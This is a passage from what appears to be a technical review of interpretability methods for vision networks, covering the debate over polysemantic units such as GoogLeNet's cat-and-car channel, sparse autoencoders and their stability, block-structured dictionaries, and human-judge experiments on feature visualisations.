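- D measures how clearly each cluster can be named. It is the gap between the cluster's best-matching caption and its second-best, averaged over clusters.

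They compared each score with scores from 20 randomised versions of the data and converted the result to a scale on which 0.5 means chance and 1 means far above chance. The index is the product of the three converted scores, so a channel at chance on all three gets 0.5³, or 0.125.

A randomly chosen late channel scored above a randomised one about 99 per cent of the time, and channels in the network's fourth stage scored much higher than those in the third. Gupta and Kumar also pasted patches into photographs at the place where a channel responded most. Patches from one of the channel's clusters raised its activation significantly more than other patches did, so the channels do respond to the things in their clusters.

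However, the calibration of S is flawed. Gupta and Kumar randomise the data for this score by rotating all the CLIP vectors together. A rotation preserves every distance, and S depends only on distances, so the "random" versions have the same S as the original. Every channel therefore scores at chance, apart from small differences in how the clustering runs, and the index effectively depends only on Q and D.

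Neither of these can distinguish a broad concept from a mixture. A ball channel whose patches fall neatly into tennis balls and golf balls would match the class labels well, get clear names and count as polysemantic. D doesn't compare the clusters with one another, so two clusters with the same name could score highly. The index is useful for choosing what to study because it finds channels whose strongest inputs fall into groups that people can name. But it can't show whether those groups have something in common, especially a shape. CLIP represents images largely by their subject, so it would put cats and cars far apart even if a channel responded to the same outline in both.

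### A second look at the cat-and-car unit

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata withdrew the original reading of channel 55, which he had helped make famous. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the best-known examples of polysemantic units in vision models were mistakes. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In*, which had ruled out any property common to cats and cars. He calls the new essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

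The Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) describes the vision experiments in detail in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. According to Cammarata, channel 55 detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards. Cat and fox faces have this outline, as do the fronts of some cars, flames, and the jets of water from a fireboat. Round things such as balls, wheels and round faces push the channel's value below zero.

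The main evidence against a common property had been the whiskers and fur in the optimised images. Cammarata attributes these to the search. Cats and dogs are very common in the training photographs and the network has strong features for them, so a search for the highest possible activation also adds whiskers and fur. His group adjusted the regularisation to keep the search close to the activations that real photographs produce. They also looked for the images that most lower the unit's value, not just those that raise it.

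The flames and the round shapes are the most persuasive part of this. Nobody would add a fireboat to a list that began with cats and cars, but the V shape predicts it. The round shapes are informative for a similar reason, since they come from the other end of the unit's range and played no part in suggesting the V. (GoogLeNet applies a ReLU to its channels, so these negative values exist only before the ReLU. Later layers receive a zero, however round the object is.)

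The V may not explain the whole response. *Zoom In* also reported that the unit responds to cat legs, which are not obviously V-shaped. A sharper test would show the unit a plain drawn V on an empty background, much as Olah and colleagues showed artificial curves to the curve detectors. If the drawn V produced only a fraction of the response to a cat's face, the unit would be responding to something else as well as the V, such as fur or whiskers.

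### A car among dog detectors

Cammarata's second correction concerns a circuit, meaning a group of units and the weights that connect them. In *Zoom In*, a clear car detector appeared to feed into several units in the next layer that mainly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues took this as a sign that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of unrelated units, from which later layers could recover it. *Zoom In* used this example to introduce the idea of superposition, and Cammarata says it was the only such circuit he ever saw.

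He now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination. According to 雷峰网, his group traced gradients through the circuit, cut connections and measured what changed. They concluded that the supposed dog units respond to things that face the camera and look the same on both sides. A car seen from the front fits that description. The signal then splits between the units that classify cars and those that classify dogs.

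The original mistake came from the objective image. The training set has many more dogs than cars, so most searches for something symmetrical and forward-facing end at a dog. This is the third case in the first table, where the starting point decides which peak the search reaches. A row of the resulting images makes the units look like dog detectors.

Whether a later unit uses the combination matters more than how the units look when visualised, because storing a car feature across several units is useful only if something later in the network recovers it. If Cammarata's tracing is right, this circuit is no longer evidence for superposition, although one circuit can't show how rare superposition is in the rest of the network.

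### Changing the architecture

When Cammarata and his colleagues first studied GoogLeNet, they could interpret almost none of the units in its last layer. 雷峰网 reports an estimate from the time of about 5 per cent. The usual explanation was superposition caused by a lack of space.

Cammarata blames the architecture, which overloaded the later layers, and weak tools, which made the result look worse. He trained a network of about the same size, with more recent design improvements, on the same data and found 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's units easy to interpret. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026) identifies the newer design as ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with residual connections. These connections add a layer's input to its output, so information can pass around the layer as well as through it.

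Both the tools and the architecture changed between the old figure of almost none and the new one of 99 per cent. But when Cammarata retrained the original architecture and examined it with the new tools, its deep layers still came out messy, so the architecture does seem to make a real difference. A lack of space can't be the whole explanation for the messiness, because the newer network had no more space than the old one.

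A defender of superposition could reply that residual connections reduce how much information each layer has to carry. In GoogLeNet, anything a later layer needs must pass through every layer in between. In a residual network, it can stay in the running total of layer outputs, so a layer's own units can specialise. On this view, the newer network needs less superposition in any one layer, and some of the superposition may have moved to the running total, where single coordinates have no special status in theory.

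Cammarata also trained versions of the network that differed in size by a factor of 300, and reports that all of them were broadly legible. In a small network one unit responds to many kinds of car, while a large network has separate units for different kinds. This is harder to explain by superposition, because particular models of car are rare in photographs, and a network with too few units should pack rare features together with unrelated ones.

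All these percentages depend on what counts as easy to interpret. Cammarata himself treats any single score for how clean a network is as a rough guide and warns against relying on it too heavily.

### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata proposes that many units respond to things that look unrelated because a unit grows like a tree during training, branching from what it already detects and then from those branches. He calls this recursive generalisation. In an example that 雷峰网 describes, a unit begins with yellow rapeseed flowers, then spreads to other yellow things, to round ones, to dogs in fields of flowers, and finally to green broccoli. Each step connects two things that have something in common, even though broccoli and a dog have little. In a language model, a unit for the letters "iy" grew to include "diy" and then "do it yourself".

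Cammarata co-authored the 2021 paper on a CLIP network in which the idea first appeared. He has since watched units change over training. When he followed the least legible units he could find in the retrained GoogLeNet, he found that they had expanded too far into neighbouring features.

Records of training are important here because a chain of four or five steps, each needing only one shared property, could connect almost any two objects. The order of the steps makes the claim testable. If a unit that responded to flowers came to respond to broccoli by way of other plants, it should have responded to those plants before broccoli, and photographs of them should still activate it to some degree. A unit that went straight from flowers to broccoli would count against the theory.

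Cammarata also tried to force a network to mix features. Layer 3b of GoogLeNet has 480 channels, and no residual connection carries information past it. He cut the layer to 10 channels and retrained the network from scratch. The ten channels remained interpretable and became broader. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing about ten detectors for curves at particular angles, and two responded to various round shapes.

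This experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, networks packed features together only when the features were rarely active. Nearly every photograph contains curves and round edges, so the theory would not predict much packing in layer 3b. The same cut in a late layer, where features represent rarer things, would be a harder test for Cammarata's view.

An optimised image of a unit that has branched out to related things is almost as misleading as one of a unit that mixes unrelated things, because in either case an image of a yellow flower doesn't show that the unit also responds to broccoli. If the unit has branched out, the researcher should keep the native axis and collect more varied examples, including weak and negative ones. A mixed unit requires a different direction, because more examples will only lengthen the list of things it responds to.

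### The case for superposition in the same network

Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on GoogLeNet's early layers, up to and including 3b. Some channels that made no sense alone turned out to help represent interpretable features. Gorton also found curve detectors that didn't correspond to any single channel. This is the most direct evidence that, at least in places, individual channels are the wrong units to interpret in this network.

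Gorton's result doesn't establish that the network holds more features than it has channels. A detector for curves at 20 degrees could lie between a channel for 10 degrees and a channel for 30, as one of many points along a continuous range. But that wouldn't explain why channels that are unreadable alone also contribute, so the result still conflicts with the broadest version of Cammarata's claim. By contrast, according to 雷峰网, Cammarata's own comparison found that autoencoder features responded to a wider range of inputs than the original units.

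Superposition is also attractive because a layer can hold many more nearly orthogonal directions than it has units. For two random directions in d dimensions, the chance that their cosine exceeds ε in absolute value is at most 2 · exp(−dε²/2). N directions form about N²/2 pairs, so all the cosines can stay below ε as long as N is less than about exp(dε²/4). For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.2, this is exp(10), or about 22,000 directions. The Kempner Institute's *Into the Rabbit Hull* starts from this kind of capacity in its study of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. Such a network has to be useful for tasks nobody specified in advance, and may need many more features than a classifier with a fixed list of classes. Cammarata's result for the classifier might therefore not carry over, although having capacity for superposition doesn't show that a network uses it.

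As for channel 55, the two readings are closer than they sound. Suppose a layer had one channel for V shapes, one for fur and one for metal:

| Input | V shape | Fur | Metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's face | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Front of a car | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Flame | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Someone looking for objects would find that the cat and car directions overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, and would call the first channel polysemantic. If they looked for properties in the same activations, they would find three channels that each respond to just one.

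A sparse autoencoder wouldn't settle the matter. Its training usually penalises the total activity of its entries, and a single "cat" entry reconstructs the cat's face with an activity of 1.41, compared with 2 for separate V and fur entries. If cats are common in the data, training will favour a cat entry even though each channel originally responded to only one thing.

The flame distinguishes the two readings because it activates the first channel but is neither a cat nor a car. Retraining the network from a different random start would provide another check. If the first network put cats and cars in one channel only because they rarely appear together, the second could just as well pair cats with aeroplanes or boats. If the V shape is useful in itself, cats, foxes, cars and flames should activate one channel again.

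So far the public replies haven't discussed these units. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, collects several reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it gives the public an unrealistic picture of how little researchers understand about leading models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. Three more detailed studies followed in November, but all are about language models: *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) and *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026). DeepTech深科技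 points out that superposition has theoretical and experimental support, which the essay doesn't overturn. Cammarata accepts that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

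## Visualising directions learned from data

When a channel responds to several unrelated things, another direction in the same layer may respond to just one of them. In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert couldn't say how to find such directions. Since then, researchers have mostly fitted them to the activations that real inputs produce. Each method relies on its own assumption about what a concept is, so two methods can return different directions for the same layer.

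### Concept vectors

The most direct method starts with a concept that the researcher already has in mind. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collected photographs showing a concept such as stripes, along with a set of random photographs, and recorded one layer's activations for both. They then trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. Its weights form a vector v, the concept activation vector, which points from the random photographs towards the striped ones. To measure whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", they computed

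S = v · ∂z(k)/∂h

for each zebra photograph, where h is the layer's activations and z(k) is the zebra logit. If S is positive, a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score.

A concept vector is a direction, so we can visualise it too. The image helps check the labels, because the classifier relies on anything that separates the two sets. If most of the striped photographs show animals on grass, v will partly measure grass, and the image may reveal this.

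The method assumes that the network represents the concept along a single direction, but it returns a direction even if the network doesn't. In a layer with 512 channels, a flat boundary can separate up to 513 photographs into any two groups, barring exact coincidences in their activations. A hundred photographs labelled at random would therefore give a perfect classifier and a meaningless direction, and the problem would show only on photographs left out of training. Kim and colleagues guarded against this by also training vectors on random sets and checking that the real concepts gave different results. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) notes another limitation, that someone has to define and label the concepts in advance.

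### Groups of channels and averaged activations

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes a method that needs no labels. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues arranged the activations for one photograph as a matrix A, with a row for each position and a column for each channel. They approximated it by non-negative matrix factorisation:

A ≈ UV, where U and V minimise |A − UV|² and contain no negative numbers

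With 196 positions, 500 channels and six groups, U is 196 × 6 and V is 6 × 500. Each row of V is a direction, and the matching column of U shows how strongly that direction is present at each position. A reader can then look at six pictures and six maps instead of 500 channels.

Ruling out negative numbers amounts to assuming that concepts only add to the activations. This suits a layer that ends in a ReLU. Directions learned this way also have no negative weights, which put random directions at a disadvantage in such a layer.

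Groups made for one photograph may not correspond to those made for another. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) therefore applies the factorisation to crops from many photographs of one class, so that the photographs share a set of directions. If a group looks mixed, the researcher can factorise its crops again in an earlier layer.

The factorisation may have more than one solution. Suppose a layer has two channels, and three positions have activations of (3, 3), (5, 4) and (4, 5). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduce these exactly, but so do (2, 1) and (1, 2), in amounts of (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2) at the three positions. The first pair of directions would give us pictures of the two channels, and the second pictures of two mixtures of them. A fourth position with activations of (5, 0) would rule out the mixtures, because they could reproduce it only with a negative amount.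 So the directions found depend on how varied the photographs are, as well as on how many groups the researcher asks for.

"Activation Atlas" (2019) recorded the activations at one random position in each of a million photographs and laid these vectors out on a flat map, with similar ones close together. It then divided the map into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell and optimised an image for each average with the cosine-weighted objective.

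An average combines everything that the layer typically represents at one kind of position, perhaps an animal's ear, its fur and the grass behind it, whereas a factorisation would try to separate these. The atlas is therefore better at showing which combinations are common than at finding their parts. If a cell contains two unlike kinds of activation, its image will show a blend that no photograph produces. A finer grid makes this less likely, but each image is then based on fewer photographs.

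### Splitting a unit by what drives it

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, keep the native unit and sort its inputs instead. They assume that a polysemantic unit has a separate circuit for each thing it responds to. A maze and a hairy dog, for example, would reach the same unit through different units in the layer below. They estimate how much lower unit i contributes to unit k as

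R(i) = a(i) · ∂a(k)/∂a(i)

where a is a unit's activation. Suppose a unit adds twice the output of a fur detector to three times the output of a grid detector. A dog that activates the fur detector at 4 and a maze that activates the grid detector at 3 give the unit similar values, 8 and 9. Their contributions are (8, 0) and (0, 9), which don't overlap at all.

For each unit in the second-to-last layer of several ResNets, Dreyer and colleagues took the 100 images that activated it most, computed these contributions for each image and used them to divide the images into two clusters. Each cluster defines a "virtual" unit, and a new image belongs to the cluster with the closer centre. For one unit in ResNet-50, one cluster showed lipstick and the other showed wild boar.

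An earlier method by O'Mahony and colleagues clusters the images by the activations of the unit's layer. It separated them less well than clustering by contributions to the unit, judging by distances between the cropped images in CLIP. The layer's activations reflect everything in the photograph, so for a unit that responded to vegetation on the horizon, a boat or an aeroplane elsewhere could make two similar cases look different. Contributions to the unit exclude most of this unrelated content.

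The method always produces two clusters when set to find two, even for units that seem to have only one meaning, such as the coral unit that Dreyer and colleagues show. The virtual units also share a single axis, so activation maximisation can't distinguish them without another term in the objective. But the method could help settle the argument over GoogLeNet's channel 55. If cat faces and car fronts activate the channel through the same lower channels, that would support Cammarata's claim that it detects a V shape.

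### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns a whole dictionary of directions at once. It takes the activation vector h, computes a much longer list z in which most entries are zero, and rebuilds h from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc · h + b_enc)
h′ = W_dec · z + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights W and biases b to minimise

|h − h′|² + λ · Σ |z(l)|, over all entries l

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so a larger λ leaves fewer entries active. Some designs replace the penalty with a fixed limit. TopK, for example, keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The assumption is that each activation vector is a sum of a few concepts from a long list, with one direction per concept.

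To visualise an entry, a researcher connects the autoencoder to the network and follows the gradient from the entry back to the pixels. Flovik's objective is

φ(x) − λ₁ · |x|² − λ₂ · TV(x)

where φ(x) is the entry's activation for image x, |x|² penalises extreme pixel values, and TV(x), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. For an entry that was most active for golf balls, the search turned noise first into circular shapes and then into objects with a golf ball's texture.

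Flovik's autoencoder takes its input from ResNet-18 after the network has averaged each channel over the image. The objective for an entry in the encoder's output is therefore the spatial average of a direction, which favours repeated patterns just as a channel average does. An image full of dimpled texture wouldn't show whether the entry responds to texture or to whole balls. The encoder also has no ReLU, so an entry can be strongly negative, and an image that maximises it shows only one end of its range.

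Each dictionary entry has two directions, which can differ considerably. Its row of encoder weights determines when it is active, and its column of decoder weights is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Suppose two concepts have the decoder directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). To recover the amount of the first concept exactly, the encoder must compute h(1) − 1.33 · h(2), which points 53 degrees away from (1, 0). An activation containing only the second concept scores 0.8 on the first concept's decoder direction but zero on its encoder row. Maximising φ therefore discourages neighbouring concepts from appearing in the image, whereas maximising the dot product with the decoder direction allows them. A caption that mentions only "feature 12 of the dictionary" doesn't specify which of these objectives the researcher used.

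### Curve detectors between the channels

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, gives the clearest example of learned directions adding something that the channels lack. Each curve channel in GoogLeNet's layer mixed3b prefers a particular orientation, and some orientations have no channel. Gorton trained an autoencoder on the part of the layer where these channels are concentrated, then measured how its entries responded to drawn curves of every orientation. Some entries closely matched known channels, and others responded most strongly to orientations that had no channel.

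The dictionary also separated mixed channels. Channel 376 of the same layer detects boundaries with fur on one side, and the dictionary represented it with one entry for boundaries in general and another for boundaries with fur. Channel 359 responds to curves in two very different orientations, and the dictionary split it into two single-curve entries and a third that responded to both. Gorton suspected that this third entry was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a higher λ. The double-curve entry became weaker and the single-curve entries became stronger.

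Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents examples without measuring how typical they are. The drawn curves are convincing evidence for the new detectors because they test responses across the whole range of orientations, not only at the peak. The experiment with λ is harder to interpret. It produced cleaner entries, but it also means the list of curve detectors depends partly on a number the researcher sets.

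### Dictionaries of different sizes

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain a network's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units can't be broken down further. They tested whether dictionaries are complete and whether dictionary entries can be broken down.

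To test whether a dictionary was complete, they moved entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the entry supplied information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rose, the smaller dictionary already had that information and the added entry duplicated it. They trained eight dictionaries on GPT-2, a small language model, with between 768 and 98,304 entries. Larger dictionaries contained entries of both kinds, so the smaller ones were incomplete.

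They then trained a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary. It broke down an entry for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The preference for sparsity encourages such compound entries. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and each shape, uses two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, uses only one. That description is sparser, although it doesn't separate colour from shape.

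Dictionary size can therefore determine whether the picture shows blue things, squares or blue squares. Leask and colleagues still think autoencoders can be useful, and advise trying several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. That seems sensible, but it means giving up the idea that a dictionary lists the network's own concepts.

### Dictionaries from different seeds

Two dictionaries of the same size can also differ because training starts from random numbers. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three dictionaries of 6,144 entries on the same activations from the vision transformer DINOv2, changing only the random seed. For each entry, they found the closest direction in another dictionary. The median cosine was 0.40, an angle of about 67 degrees, and 29 per cent of entries had a match with a cosine above 0.7.

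In DINOv2's 768-dimensional activation space, the closest of 6,144 random directions to a given entry would typically have a cosine of only about 0.14, so the dictionaries match much better than chance. But most entries have no close counterpart, and a visualisation of one may show something that another run wouldn't produce. The dictionaries were trained on just 512 photographs, which may exaggerate the disagreement. In Delisle and Tan's language models, with five million tokens of text, roughly half of the entries recurred. Paulo and Belrose (2025) had found that about 30 per cent recurred in another language model.

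In several language models, the most important entries were the least likely to recur. Of the 50 entries whose removal did the most damage in GPT-2, about 47 had no match in another run. Delisle and Tan traced this to a few extremely large activations, which cause a single direction to account for up to 99.9 per cent of the variance. An autoencoder can represent that direction in many ways. If the direction is (1, 0), the autoencoder can use one entry pointing along it with an activity of 1. It can also use two entries pointing along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with an activity of 0.625, because their second coordinates cancel. TopK limits only the number of active entries, so it doesn't favour either solution if both fit within the limit. A penalty on total activity favours the single entry, because its total is 1 instead of 1.25.

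Defenders of autoencoders can point to a partial remedy. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction. In the affected language models, the share of the top 50 entries that recurred rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent, but the rest of the dictionary became no more stable. The remedy didn't clearly help in DINOv2, where the median cosine rose slightly, to 0.42, but the share of entries with a match above 0.7 fell to 17 per cent.

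Another reply is that individual entries may be the wrong thing to compare. According to Delisle and Tan, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the subspaces spanned by the entries largely recur even when the entries don't, and that the stable entries carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Flovik similarly found that the dictionary changed between ten training runs, but suppressing the main "church" entry consistently removed the network's ability to recognise churches, with little effect on other classes. A dictionary can evidently be reliable for changing what a network does even if the list of entries isn't reproducible.

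### Random networks and random dictionaries

Dictionary entries that reflect what a network has learned should make less sense in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on both trained language models and ones with random weights. A separate language model read text that activated each entry, described the entry, and used that description to predict which words in other text would activate it. In larger models, the descriptions were often about as accurate for the random networks as for the trained ones.

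A random network still passes on some of the structure in its input. Each word starts with its own vector, and random layers don't erase the differences, so an autoencoder can find an entry for a particular word in a network that has never been trained. Heap and colleagues found that entries in later layers depended less on single tokens in trained networks, whereas in random networks they stayed tied to one or a few. Earlier studies of a one-layer language model and of chess games had found clearer differences between trained and random networks. These results are compatible with autoencoders finding learned concepts, but a good description of an entry doesn't establish that it is one.

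Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version the decoder directions stayed fixed at random values, and in another the encoder did. In a third, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting point. This third version performed about as well as a fully trained autoencoder on how well a language model could describe its entries (0.87 compared with 0.90), how well single entries identified concepts (0.69 and 0.72), and how precisely researchers could edit facts through the entries (0.73 and 0.72).

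The third version is less random than it sounds, because its autoencoders could still learn a great deal. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its starting point. In the model's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully frozen versions are a stricter test and did worse, explaining about 0.6 of the variance, compared with 0.85 for the trained autoencoder and 0.79 for the third version. With a random encoder, only about 30 per cent of entries scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

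Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, three of four autoencoder designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered nearly all of them and the other three almost none. The researchers describe their work as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. TopK's success supports that distinction because it shows that autoencoders can recover the features, but someone who looked only at the reconstruction error would struggle to tell when they had.

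Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested autoencoders on three image networks and three sets of photographs. They divided each photograph into 16 squares and had one model describe each square. A language model then named the concept behind an entry and predicted the entry's activity in other squares. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In a small survey, it tended to agree with people's results. The table below gives each design's average over the nine combinations of network and photograph set.

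| Autoencoder | Share of entries active | Average interpretability score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with an activity penalty | 50% | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit, which picks entries one at a time | 0.8% | 0.35 |

These scores are low, even though the autoencoders explained between 89 and 99 per cent of the variance. Other common measures of quality mostly did not agree with this score or with each other. However, two of the three designs were hardly sparse, and the one that was sparse scored highest, so the results are little evidence against well-tuned sparse dictionaries. Chiaburu and colleagues also acknowledge that captions lose visual detail. An entry for a particular curve could score badly simply because the captions never mention curves. Explaining most of the variance is weak evidence of quality in any case. Delisle and Tan found that their dictionaries for DINOv2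 left only 1.3 per cent of the variance unexplained, but 34 per cent once they excluded the dominant direction.

### Subspaces instead of directions

If subspaces recur more reliably than the directions inside them, the subspace may be the better unit. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, a group at Goodfire that includes Cammarata, train autoencoders whose entries are small blocks of directions:

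h ≈ Σ z(g) · D(g), over the few active blocks g

Here D(g) is a set of b directions and z(g) is a list of b coordinates. The length |z(g)| measures how strongly the concept is present, and the coordinates indicate which version. When b is 1, this is an ordinary dictionary. Only the number of active blocks is limited, so each active block can use all its coordinates freely.

Suppose a layer represents a curve's orientation θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ). A direction at angle α has the value cos(θ − α), which is highest for a curve at angle α. A dictionary with twelve evenly spaced directions will therefore appear to contain twelve curve detectors, and one with six will appear to contain six. If the layer also represents (cos 2θ, sin 2θ), some directions will respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180 degrees.

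Fel and colleagues report this kind of structure in GoogLeNet. One block responded to curves at every orientation, whereas each channel or ordinary dictionary entry covered a narrow range. Of the variation in the block's output, 59 per cent repeated once per full turn, 18 per cent twice and 12 per cent three times. They suggest that curve channels with a 180-degree pattern read the part that repeats twice. If they are right, the double-curve entry that Gorton suspected was a failure may have reflected real structure in the layer.

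Maximising a single number shows little of the circle of curve orientations that the block represents. The point (cos θ, sin θ) has length √(cos²θ + sin²θ) = 1 at every orientation, so maximising length does not favour any one curve. The search will return a single curve whose angle depends on the starting noise, and the image will not show that the block covers all the other angles. Maximising one direction inside the block fixes the angle, but makes it look as though the network has a separate detector for that angle. Producing several varied images would show more orientations, but not that they form a circle.

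Fel and colleagues therefore choose several points inside a block and optimise an image towards each. In DINOv3, a more recent relative of DINOv2, the images changed gradually from leafy cabbage to cauliflower along paths through one block. The points lie among activations from real photographs, and patches from those photographs show the same change. By contrast, the smooth sequence that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert produced by interpolating between two channels was weak evidence, because their method encouraged smoothness.

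Fel and colleagues compared blocks with single directions by counting the bits each needs to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Listing which 10 of 1,000 blocks are active takes about 78 bits, while listing 30 of 3,000 separate directions takes about 239. But larger blocks need more coordinates, which adds bits back. For DINOv3, the total number of bits was lowest with two to four dimensions per block, and blocks allowed 16 dimensions used about three on average.

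This is good evidence that many of DINOv3's concepts vary in more than one way, though a shorter description isn't necessarily easier to understand. Fel and colleagues also tested their method on artificial data made from circles, spheres and similar shapes. Blocks recovered 93 to 97 per cent of each shape's variation, while an ordinary dictionary recovered about 53 per cent. That test favours blocks, because the data follow the assumption behind them. The researcher still has to choose the size and number of blocks. The coordinates inside a block also have no natural axes, since any rotation describes the same activations. Fel and colleagues display them along the directions of greatest variation in the data, a convenient convention that needn't match any distinction the network makes.

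## Experiments with human judges

Most of the evidence that learned directions are clearer than channels comes from examples researchers picked or scores another model calculated. A few groups have tested this with people instead. Nearly all used versions of one task, which measures how well someone can predict a unit's response to new images after seeing what activates it.

### Choosing between two images

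*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task. One side of the screen shows a participant nine images that activate a unit most, and the other shows nine that activate it least. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from each end of the unit's range, and the participant picks the one that seems likely to activate the unit strongly. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time. Participants don't have to name what the unit responds to, so the result, unlike Network Dissection's, doesn't depend on a list of concepts.

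The unit was a GoogLeNet channel averaged over all positions and measured before the ReLU. The same average served both to optimise images and to rank photographs, so aggregation can't explain a difference between the two. In the first experiment, ten people who knew convolutional networks judged 45 channels. They were right 82 per cent of the time when the reference images were optimised and 92 per cent when they were photographs. Without references they were close to chance. In a second experiment, 23 people saw only one reference image at a time, and were right 73 per cent of the time with a photograph and about 65 per cent with an optimised image. Experts did no better than lay people. Channels picked by hand for their readable images were only slightly easier than random ones, and the difference wasn't significant.

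Photographs arguably had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. That is reasonable, but the channel average may still have made the optimised images less helpful, since it encourages repeated fragments. The researchers left images made for single neurons and for combinations of units to later work.

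The task is also a weak test of the supposed advantage of optimised images, which is that they separate what a unit responds to from things that merely accompany it. Someone who wrongly thinks a bird detector responds to branches will still pick the photograph of a bird on a branch.

### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues therefore changed the test images in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel, with the activation again averaged over positions, and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square over one part. In one copy the square lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more. If the channel responds to birds, for example, covering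 the branch a bird is sitting on should make little difference.

Participants were right about 67 per cent of the time with optimised images as references and 66 to 67 per cent with photographs or other alternatives. They reached 60 per cent with no references, because covering the main object in a photograph usually matters more than covering the background. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was still visible would have been right 63 per cent of the time. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the other participants.

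Barez and colleagues define an explanation's utility as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. By that measure, photographs improved accuracy by roughly 40 points in the first task and 6 or 7 in the second. Optimised images helped about as much as photographs in the second task, even though they were supposed to be most useful for that kind of question. However, a square of fixed size is imprecise and may cover the bird and the branch together.

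### Comparing networks by their channels

In 2023 the same group used the first task to compare nine image networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses. A unit was a channel averaged over positions or, in vision transformers, a unit of a feed-forward layer. With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80 per cent for every network, and no network did better than GoogLeNet, the oldest. Optimised images were less helpful than photographs in every network where the researchers tried them. (They made none for the transformers, because they found no method they trusted.)

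Accuracy depended heavily on how extreme the test photographs were. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the test with photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top, and with equally moderate ones from the low end. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were optimised images.

People did slightly worse on ConvNeXt, one of the networks tested, than on GoogLeNet. Cammarata later found nearly every last-layer unit in this design easy to interpret. The two results needn't conflict, since Cammarata judged one layer with different tools, while Zimmermann and colleagues drew units from many layers. Their sample also included the outputs of residual blocks, which are running totals whose individual channels have no special status in theory.

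The researchers state that their approach assumes features lie along individual units. They find it somewhat encouraging that participants beat chance, but acknowledge that this doesn't rule out other arrangements. People can do well even on a thoroughly mixed unit. Suppose a unit responds to cats and cars, and the references show five cats and four cars. If the new photographs show a car and a flower, most people will pick the car and be right. *SemanticLens*, a toolkit for inspecting networks, treats clarity and polysemanticity as separate properties. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) defines clarity as how easily a person can see the common theme in a set of examples, and polysemanticity as whether the examples contain several distinct themes. The two-image task doesn't measure either property exactly.

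### Scores that stand in for people

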